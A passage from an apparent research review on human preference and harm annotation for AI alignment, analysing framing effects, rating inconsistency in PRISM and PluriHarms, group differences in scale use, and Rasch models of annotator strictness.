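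Across all the prompts, longer responses got higher scores in both formats, and the effect was weaker in audio (p = 0.045). That difference depended on the voice, because in a follow-up on 30 prompts, length had a larger effect with one expressive voice than it had for readers. Readers who declared a winner had scored the two responses an average of 42 points apart, compared with 28 points for listeners. A developer who counts only gaps above a fixed size as real preferences would therefore discard more of the listeners' judgments.

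Switching from text to audio changed the information annotators received, even though the wording of the responses and the question stayed the same. A voice adds tone and pace, and it removes formatting and the chance to skim. Someone who prefers a short answer when listening and a long one when reading may want different things in the two situations. In that case there is no bias to correct, and a company building a voice assistant should collect its preference data in audio.

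Broukhim and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, race, education and command of English. They found that controlling for education didn't change the results, but they did not report whether the effect of listening differed between groups. Fluent listeners and people still learning English might respond very differently to a long spoken answer, but only one participant described their English as conversational. The study's 94 participants were also too few to measure anything but a very large difference between groups.

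### An interview before the labeling

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) does report the effect of a change in form by group. Its 104 annotators, from the United States and Canada, rated the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Before starting, 60 of them read a short story about a related public dispute, discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own experience, and received a summary of the conversation to keep beside them while labeling. The other 44 went straight to labeling.

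Annotators who were interviewed gave higher harm ratings than those who were not, averaging 3.12 compared with 2.78 (p = 0.03). The researchers had recruited half of each group for having relevant experience, such as having migrated to the country where they lived, and half for lacking it. Interviewed annotators' ratings were 0.40 points higher among people without the experience and 0.28 points higher among people with it.

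Munir and colleagues describe the effect as larger for people without relevant experience. Both increases were statistically significant, but the researchers did not report a test of the difference between them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3, the 0.12 difference between the increases has a margin of error of at least 0.3, and more after accounting for each person having rated ten posts. The two groups may therefore have reacted equally, or people with relevant experience may have reacted more.

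In describing recruitment, the researchers don't mention randomly assigning annotators to the interview, and the two groups also read different introductions to the study. A larger share of the interviewed annotators worked on the immigration posts (60%, compared with 45% of the others), which could affect the averages. But when the researchers compared ratings post by post, ratings rose for 25 of the 30 posts, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the whole increase. Annotators who were asked about their experience of prejudice may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to find more harm.

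An interview is a much bigger intervention than a new wording, and like an emphasis frame, it gives people new considerations. For posts about gender, it may also have moved annotators in opposite directions. The average harm rating barely changed, from 2.94 without the interview to 2.88 with it, but the ratings became more spread out. The researchers had too few of these posts for a firm conclusion and did not report which annotators moved in which direction.

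## Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Dsouza and Kovatchev could not measure ordinary inconsistency, because none of their students repeated a task in the same format. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which one person had rated the same text twice or two very similar texts. They argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's judgments. They also tested whether some kinds of people are less consistent than others, and found almost no evidence that they are.

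### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, each with its own typical sign and remedy:

| Kind | What the annotator does | Typical sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Different ratings of an identical item at different times | Leave the response out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | Different ratings of equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
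| Measurement artifact | Misreads the text, the task or the scale | Ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Train on the response |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same policy question at different times were often only weakly related. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference carries more information than a non-attitude because it shows which considerations the person had in mind at the time.

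Besides repeating and rewording items, developers could swap the positions of two responses to identify people who choose by position, or compare answers to related items to see whether someone has a coherent view. Only rewording tests directly for framing effects. None of these tests can identify annotators who consistently apply their own reading of a word like "helpful", so developers would need other methods, such as differential item functioning analysis, which compares how groups answer individual items.

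### How the researchers matched prompts

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots about topics of their choice. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After their opening message, participants saw up to four responses from different models. After each later message, they saw two responses from the model they had rated highest.

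*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 on how harmful it would be for a chatbot to give a helpful and accurate answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people.

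Many of these differences are not contradictions. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the annotator may simply have liked one better. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs were not equivalent and that one prompt in each was more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 differences the annotator correctly gave the more harmful prompt the higher rating.

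Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set in the appendix, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Pairing different models' responses to each opening message would give a similar number, at most 48,066, since there are 8,011 conversations with up to six such pairs each. If the larger set was built this way, most of its "inconsistencies" are cases in which someone preferred one model's answer to another's, which is what PRISM was designed to record.

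### Identical responses with different scores

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In the most extreme example, one person gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would produce it. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Their example of an artifact is a response that only repeated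 the user's message, which the same person scored 47 once and 1 elsewhere.

The researchers acknowledge that these labels rest on their own judgment of the content. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange, so unsurprisingly they labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was labelled a non-attitude. The PRISM results are therefore weak evidence about the topics groups are most likely to disagree on.

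The researchers describe the 44 cases as repeated ratings on different occasions, but some annotators probably saw both copies of a response side by side. PRISM showed two responses from the same model after each message following the first, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several published examples are clearly replies to later messages, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some people may not have moved one of the sliders. Scoring two adjacent copies differently would be a sign of confusion or haste rather than a change of opinion over time.

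### The reactor prompts

PluriHarms provides the test of rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of its seven prompt pairs to be equivalent, so they expected each annotator to rate both versions about the same. Overall, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the share depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm rating, version 1 | Average harm rating, version 2 | Differences above 30 points |
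|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave a rating of 100 to a prompt asking for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave a 0 to a prompt asking for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. The researchers consider these the same dangerous request in different technical language, and conclude that the annotator reacted to the wording.

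That conclusion depends on the prompts being equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. If the two reactor prompts came from the same request, they had instructed the model to make one riskier than the other. An operator also seems more likely to have a legitimate reason to "maximize power output" than to "rapidly increase reactivity."

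The app prompts are even less clearly equivalent. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and has no such reassurance. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a similar reassurance as a real difference when they classified a pair of prompts about self-injury.

They also ran a survey in which 15 people rated both versions of two prompt pairs adapted from PluriHarms. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, with a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies shifts of about 26 and 10 points. Only one shift was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The researchers also report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is inconsistent with an average shift of 26 points on one pair. Even if those two people had moved by the full 99 points and everyone else by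 14, the average would have shifted by only 25. The researchers describe the survey as supplementary and not designed as a controlled experiment, and it adds little to the PluriHarms results.

### Inattention and ordinary inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. These findings count against the simpler explanation for scores of 100 and 0, that the annotator wasn't paying attention.

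Passing the checks is not strong evidence of attention throughout the task. Everyone in the PluriHarms analysis passed them, because Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed. But there were only three checks among more than 150 prompts, and a session typically lasted over an hour. Someone who answered one prompt in ten carelessly would have a 73% chance of passing all three, and 19% of their pairs would contain at least one careless rating.

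The reply about content is more convincing. Careless answers should also have made ratings of the Goldman Sachs pair inconsistent, because a random rating would usually be more than 30 points from the average of 6. But only 5% of annotators' ratings differed by that much. Carelessness therefore explains only a small part of the 22% and 24% for the other two pairs, unless people paid less attention to the harder prompts.

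Attentive people can also change their minds, but PluriHarms can't show how often because nobody rated the same prompt twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates how often this happens when people compare chatbot responses. Ten participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about the participant. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

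They favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% for responses they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. A change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, so not all of the remaining 32% were reversals.

Ignoring ties, people who picked their usual favorite 80% of the time on each occasion would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If researchers showed such people the same comparison under two wordings, nearly a third would switch answers and seem to react to the wording, even if it had no effect.

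Inconsistency of this kind can create a difference between groups without any framing effect if one group is less consistent than the other. Suppose everyone in two groups leans toward response A, but members of the first group choose it 90% of the time and members of the second 80%. Reward models trained separately on the two groups would put A ahead by 2.20 in the first and 1.39 in the second. A developer might conclude that the first group cares more about whatever makes A better, when its members are only more consistent.

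### Inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings

To compare annotators' consistency across many prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues devised another measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated

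$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the annotator's ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings of prompts on one theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. Most annotators averaged below 1. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences, but it isn't a direct measure of consistency. Someone who rates a mild privacy prompt 20 and a serious one 80 will have a higher ratio than someone who rates every privacy prompt 60, though the first person may be judging more carefully.

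Annotators with below-median ratios rated content as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between annotators' ratios and their average harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators' ratings are biased toward leniency, and that filtering out these annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

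Their appendix supports smaller figures. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% apparently comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, but filtering out inconsistent annotators accounts for only 17 of them, or 11% of the 150.

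Even that figure partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose their prompts. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale, where opinion is often divided and a small change in the panel can reverse the majority. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some labels too.

### Could the top of the scale explain the pattern?

The link between low ratios and high harm ratings may come partly from the scale's upper limit of 100. If an annotator gives most prompts high ratings, their ratings of harmful prompts cluster near that limit. The ratio divides by the variance of each annotator's own ratings, which corrects for annotators who use a narrow range throughout, but not for clustering that mainly affects prompts in harm themes.

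In this invented example, the severe annotator gives every prompt 30 points more than the lenient one does, up to the limit of 100:

| Annotator | Five prompts in a harm theme | Five other prompts | Average rating | Ratio for the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 45 | 0.27 |
| Severe | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 72 | 0.12 |

The two annotators are equally consistent, but the severe one's ratio is less than half the other's. Without the limit of 100, both ratios would be 0.27.

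A more realistic spread of ratings gives a smaller effect. Suppose that, on a scale without ends, an annotator's ratings would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 points overall and 33 within harm themes, and would average 10 points higher within those themes. If the ratings are then cut off at 0 and 100, an annotator with an average of 46 would have a ratio of 0.93, and one with an average of 58 would have a ratio of 0.85. In the researchers' statistical model, annotators' ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A ceiling could therefore produce a substantial part of the pattern, though this depends on the assumed spread. If most themes contained mild prompts, the bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect. Recalculating the ratios without the prompts that an annotator rates close to 0 or 100 would help to show how much of the pattern comes from the ends of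 the scale.

Another objection is that better statistical models could treat inconsistency as noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend toward leniency. The strength of this reply depends on how strongly inconsistency is linked to leniency, so the ceiling matters here too.

Their other reply, which doesn't depend on this link, is that a response with no information about someone's values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. A model that gives each annotator a single reliability score could give the same low score to someone who clicks at random and someone who always reacts to the word "avoid". Rewording the question would show what had influenced the second person, but asking the random clicker again wouldn't help.

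### Annotators' traits explained almost none of the inconsistency

To find out who is inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from annotators' race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics and religiosity. They also used social media use, experience of online toxicity and three psychological factors based on questionnaires about values, morality and empathy. The model for PluriHarms covered 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators.

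No trait was significant at the 5% level. Gender came closest, with women's ratios an estimated 0.044 higher than men's (margin of error ±0.047). The estimates were 0.031 (±0.076) for Black annotators and −0.029 (±0.059) for white annotators. Political views had a coefficient of −0.015, with a standard error of 0.012. The researchers report a similar result for PRISM but give coefficients only for PluriHarms.

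The subject of the prompts mattered much more. About half of the variance that the traits didn't explain was between themes, and only 11% was between annotators. The rest reflected how individual annotators rated particular themes.

This result is evidence against the simplest form of group-dependent framing sensitivity, in which members of some groups have less settled opinions and are easier to sway on almost any subject. Such people would probably rate prompts on the same theme more erratically, and the model would probably have detected a large difference. The result also makes it less likely that unequal consistency alone produces big differences between groups in harm ratings. It agrees with Coppock and colleagues' finding that most groups react about equally to the treatments in survey experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that small effects may exist, but conclude that developers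 can't find inconsistent annotators by screening for demographic traits.

### Equally inconsistent groups can move in opposite directions

The ratio in the appendix's model measures the spread of ratings across different prompts on the same theme. Most of those prompts are not reworded versions of each other, so the model doesn't test how annotators react to rewording. Two groups could have the same average ratio and still react differently to a particular word.

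If the researchers used the differences between reworded prompts instead, they would need to consider the direction of each difference as well as its size. Suppose that two groups both give a prompt an average rating of 50, and that a new wording raises one group's ratings by 20 points and lowers the other's by 20. Everyone would be inconsistent by 20 points, so group membership would not predict inconsistency, but the gap between the groups would grow from 0 to 40 points.

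The two versions of the app prompt had almost the same average rating, but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, so the changes in each direction must have nearly canceled out. Random inconsistency would produce this pattern, and so would two groups reacting in opposite ways.

Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits had a small effect on the harm ratings themselves, alone explaining 2.3% of the variance. Some traits also changed how strongly people reacted to particular content. For example, the gap between white annotators' ratings and others' varied with how closely a prompt involved criminal activity. Rewording a prompt to sound more criminal might therefore affect the two groups differently. However, these interactions were tiny, at about 0.03 of a standard deviation each, and the 21 significant ones came from more than 800 possible combinations of traits and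 prompt features.

A direct test would subtract each annotator's rating of one version from their rating of the other and compare the average signed difference between groups. PluriHarms contains the ratings and traits needed, but not enough annotators or prompts to detect modest effects. The reactor pair has 91 annotators. If the differences have a standard deviation of about 27 points, as the figures for all seven pairs suggest, a comparison of two equal groups would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and the average shift for the whole sample was only 15 points.

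Such a test would still examine only the text being judged, because every PluriHarms annotator answered the same question on the same scale. The 15-person survey came closer to varying the instructions. In its published example of a chatbot response, the question was "How much do you like this answer?" in one version and "How much do you prefer this response?" in the other. But Ghafouri and colleagues report framing results only for the reworded prompts.

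## Ratings by American and German groups, and how groups use a scale

Groups of annotators may use the same scale differently, even when they answer the same question. One group might agree with statements more readily, or choose the ends of the scale more often, than another group that sees the same qualities in a response. Survey researchers call such a habit a response style. An analyst comparing groups' ratings can easily mistake a difference in response style for a difference of opinion.

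Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven did not say where they lived). Each participant read five chatbot exchanges, drawn at random from a set of 1,761 about gender-related subjects. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each response was toxic, showed stereotypical gender bias, was helpful, was sensitive and open, and was emotionally aware. The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, which was given either no special instructions or a role to play, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

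To compare groups, the researchers reduced the five possible answers to disagree, neutral and agree. They estimated how much each trait changed the odds of a higher answer, holding the other traits constant. In the table, 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| The response was... | Men vs. women | Conservatives vs. liberals | Black vs. white participants | Germany vs. United States |
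|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.82* | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Stereotypically biased | 0.79* | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Helpful | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Sensitive and open | 1.07 | 1.28* | 1.58* | 0.98 |
| Emotionally aware | 1.01 | 1.27* | 1.44* | 1.08 |

Ali and colleagues describe these results as percentages, such as men rating responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a reduction in the odds, not in the rating. If 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 26% of men would. In the abstract, conservatives gave 27.9% higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the body of the paper gives that figure for sensitivity. The regression tables match the body, with 27.9% for sensitivity and 27.1% for emotional awareness.

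Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Seven of the 70 comparisons in the full analysis were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. Three of the seven would remain significant after correction for the number of tests: men saw less stereotypical bias than women, Black participants saw more sensitivity than white participants, and people aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than people under 31 did. Neither of the two results for conservatives would remain significant.

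### Do some groups simply agree more?

Black participants' odds ratios were almost exactly 1 for toxicity and bias. If they agreed more readily with any statement, their odds ratios should be above 1 in every row of the table. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.83 to 1.24 for toxicity, so a habit strong enough to explain the 1.58 for sensitivity would almost certainly have shown up there. Men's results are similar evidence against a general habit of disagreeing, because men disagreed more with the two critical statements but not with the three favorable ones.

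A milder habit of agreeing could still be part of the explanation if another difference masked its effect. Suppose this habit multiplied Black participants' odds of agreeing with each statement by 1.2, and they also liked the responses more. Liking the responses might multiply their odds of agreeing with praise by another 1.2 and divide their odds of agreeing with criticism by 1.2. The combined figures would be 1.44 for praise and 1.00 for criticism, which closely match the actual figures for emotional awareness, toxicity and bias. But the figure for helpfulness would also be 1.44, and the actual one was 1.11, with a margin of error of about 0.88 to 1.40. The helpfulness ratings are therefore the main evidence against this combination, and they only narrowly exclude it.

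The researchers also removed people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly, or gave the same answer to all five statements, such as someone who agreed with everything, including both "toxic" and "helpful". These rules excluded about a quarter of the people recruited. The exclusions make the remaining ratings more trustworthy, but they also mean the study can't show how common strong response styles were in each group.

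Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found a pattern that looks more like a response style. They asked one sample of Americans how offensive Reddit comments were and another how polite work emails were, both on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian participants, Black participants rated the comments 0.18 points more offensive and the emails 0.19 points more polite. People who are quicker to take offense should find emails less polite, so higher ratings on both scales suggest a tendency to choose higher numbers.

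But the groups could also really differ, both in how they react to rude comments and in what they consider good manners at work. Pei and Jurgens favor this kind of explanation and treat the differences as valid cultural judgments. Because different people did the two tasks, no one can check whether the same individuals chose high numbers in both. The differences are also less certain than the published standard errors suggest, because the statistical model allowed for differences between texts but treated each person's 50 or so ratings as if they came from different people. The comments were rated by 262 people, and a representative sample of that many Americans would include only about 35 Black participants.

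### Different meanings and different languages

Even without any response style, the groups may have understood the statements differently. Ali and colleagues gave participants a definition of each quality, and defined sensitivity and openness as the ability to give thoughtful, encouraging and open responses that promote personal growth and transparent conversation. A response can be encouraging without being open. If one group paid more attention to encouragement and the other to openness, their ratings would differ even if both groups valued encouragement and openness equally.

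This explanation fits the results for Black participants and conservatives, whose ratings differed only on sensitivity and emotional awareness. The same results could also reflect a real difference in what these groups notice or appreciate in a response. The study can't separate the two explanations because it used only one statement for each quality. It would help to ask some randomly chosen participants whether the response was "encouraging" and others whether it was "open".

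Translation also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers translated the exchanges with DeepL, an automatic translation service, and a native speaker checked the translations. Participants saw the whole survey in English or German depending on where they lived, so the comparison between countries is also a comparison between languages. The lack of a significant difference may mean that Americans and Germans judged the responses alike, or that the translation offset a real difference. In one published example, the German prompt contains a word-for-word translation of an English slang insult, a compound that German speakers would hardly use.

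Language could affect the political comparison too. The statistical model includes a single adjustment for country, which assumes that conservatives and liberals differ by the same amount in the United States and Germany. If the German word for "sensitive" appealed more to German conservatives than to German liberals, this would appear in the results as a difference between conservatives and liberals in general. The results for Black participants are less likely to have this problem, because most of the 138 probably lived in the United States.

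### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven small language models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not.

| Ratings compared | Quality scored | Average difference in score |
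|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the last two, about five more responses in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Training on ratings of one quality didn't significantly change the other. For example, responses from models trained on women's toxicity ratings were not significantly more emotionally aware than those from models trained on men's.

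Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. A likely reason is that the models learned a less demanding standard from people who readily accept a response as emotionally aware. The choice of GPT-4o-mini as judge may also matter. Its judgments agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but a model that had perfectly learned Black participants' idea of emotional awareness would still lose points wherever that idea differed from the standard GPT-4o-mini applied.

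Whether a response style could have caused these differences depends on how the researchers turned ratings into training pairs. They describe the preferred response in each pair as the one participants rated higher. If both ratings came from the same group, that group's habit of rating everything higher by the same amount would cancel out. But the researchers also seem to treat each rating as a decision to accept or reject a response. In that case, a group that agrees more readily would accept more responses.

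The differences were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings, so any accidental feature of those ratings would also appear in every model. Members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training models on ratings from two random halves of the white participants would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Without this comparison, the experiment reasonably supports the claim that training can carry differences between sets of ratings into a model's behavior, but not Ali and colleagues' conclusion that the groups "differ fundamentally" in how they judge harm.

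In another experiment, training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a two-point scale. Everyone had used the five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales afterward by merging answers and, for the two-point version, discarding neutral ones. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by simplifying existing ratings, not how people respond to different scales. A person who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may not answer as the merged ratings imply, especially someone who would have chosen the midpoint. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to different scales, as Kern and colleagues did with layouts.

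### Comparing people who hold the same view

Psychologists have developed ways to check whether a question works alike in different groups. A common approach describes each answer as

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{perception} + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the average answer of people who perceive none of the quality, the loading is how much the answer rises with each unit perceived, and the error is random scatter. Suppose two groups both perceive 2 units of sensitivity in a response. If the first group has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 1, its average answer is 3. If the second group has the same loading but an intercept of 1.5, its average is 3.5. If instead its intercept is 1 and its loading is 0.5, its average is 2, and the gap between the groups widens for more sensitive responses.

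Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe four levels of measurement invariance:

- Configural: the same questions measure the same underlying judgments in every group.
- Weak: the loadings are also equal.
- Strong: the intercepts are also equal, so a difference between groups' average answers reflects a difference in what they perceive.
- Strict: the amount of error is also equal.

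A related test checks for differential item functioning, where people from different groups answer a question differently even though they match on what the questions are meant to measure. In an invented example, an analyst sorts people by their overall view of a chatbot's response, using their answers to many other statements, and then counts how many agree that the response is "helpful" or "sensitive". In group 1, 40% of people have an unfavorable view, 40% a mixed view and 20% a favorable view. In group 2, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%.

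| Overall view | "Helpful", group 1 | "Helpful", group 2 | "Sensitive", group 1 | "Sensitive", group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | 20% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Mixed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Favorable | 80% | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Whole group | 44% | 56% | 44% | 69% |

Group 2 agrees more often with both statements. The 12-point gap for "helpful" reflects its more favorable view of the response, and it disappears among people who view the response equally favorably. For "sensitive", group 2's odds of agreeing are twice group 1's among people with the same view of the response, whatever that view is. This difference is called differential item functioning, and it accounts for about half of the 25-point gap. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the same idea to exam questions, calls a constant shift of this kind uniform and measures it in log-odds.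 Here the shift is 0.69.

As Graziotin (2020) explains in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, differential item functioning isn't necessarily a sign of bias, so researchers have to investigate why the groups answered differently. Group 2 may have understood "sensitive" differently, or noticed a kind of sensitivity that the other statements don't cover. Confusing wording, such as a double negative, is another common cause.

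The test can also miss a response style. If group 2 agreed more readily with every statement, no single statement would stand out, and the analyst would overestimate how favorably its members viewed the response. Including critical statements helps, because a group that agrees more readily will agree more with criticism as well as praise. Ali and colleagues' five statements include both kinds, but each measures a different quality, so they provide little basis for matching participants. Matching would require several statements about sensitivity alone.

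Neither test measures framing sensitivity unless researchers also randomize the wording and repeat the test for each version.

### Age and the scatter of hate speech ratings

Sang and Stanton tested measurement invariance with 170 annotators and two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral. They started with 39 statements about a post, such as that it encourages violence, and kept 13 that measured five underlying judgments. They then compared annotators aged 18 to 33 with older ones. At each step, they required more of the model to be the same in both groups. A low p-value means the added requirement made the model fit significantly worse.

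| Requirement added | Increase in misfit (chi-squared) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings (weak) | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| Equal intercepts (strong) | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| Equal error (strict) | 44.0 | 0.00003 |

Only strict invariance failed, mainly because of the statements about violence and groundless accusations. This means the error was unequal between age groups, so one group's answers were more scattered. It doesn't mean that group judged the posts more harshly or understood the statements differently. Sang and Stanton conclude that older annotators have different beliefs about such posts, but the test doesn't show this.

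More scatter would still make a group's preferences look weaker than they are, as any inconsistency does. But even the evidence of unequal scatter is weak, because only 27 annotators were over 33 and the least restrictive model has 49 parameters for each age group. With so few older annotators, the test could also have missed substantial differences in loadings or intercepts.

### Estimating how strict each annotator is

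If many annotators rate overlapping sets of texts, researchers can estimate how strict each one is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does so for ratings of summaries with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates several influences on a rating:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to get a high score on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. A rater whose strictness is 0.69 higher than another's has half the odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores.

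*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reports that its estimates of annotators' strictness had a reliability of 94%, so some annotators were consistently stricter than others. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, 2022) describes a public dataset whose hate speech scores take annotators' strictness into account, so a comment that happened to get strict annotators doesn't end up with a misleading score.

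An annotator's strictness can depend on the content, but the basic formula gives each annotator a single strictness score. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. A single score would average out this difference, so the researchers tested for it separately.

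Using language models as raters wouldn't avoid the problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied Rasch models to hate speech ratings by nine language models. The language models differed from people in strictness, use of the scale and sensitivity to question order.

A Rasch model's estimate of an annotator's strictness also doesn't show why the annotator is strict. Someone who finds most comments slightly more hateful than other people do would get the same estimate as someone who sees the same amount of hate as others but prefers higher numbers. Adjusting for strictness therefore removes differences of opinion along with differences in how people use the scale.

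### Severity as seen and as scored

An image generator given the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory" produced a picture that East Asian women most often gave a harm score of 4 out of 4, while East Asian men most often gave it 2. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two steps behind such scores in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Annotators first perceive an image as more or less severe, partly because of their own experiences, and then express that perception as a number. The women may have found the picture more disturbing than the men did, or they may have found it equally disturbing but chosen a higher score for that level of severity.

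Mishra and colleagues compare scores with a reference that divides images into safe and unsafe. The reference is either the judgment of trained experts following guidelines or the scores of all annotators outside the group being studied. They don't place all annotators' perceptions on a common scale, as a Rasch model does, because they argue that this would treat real differences in perspective as error.

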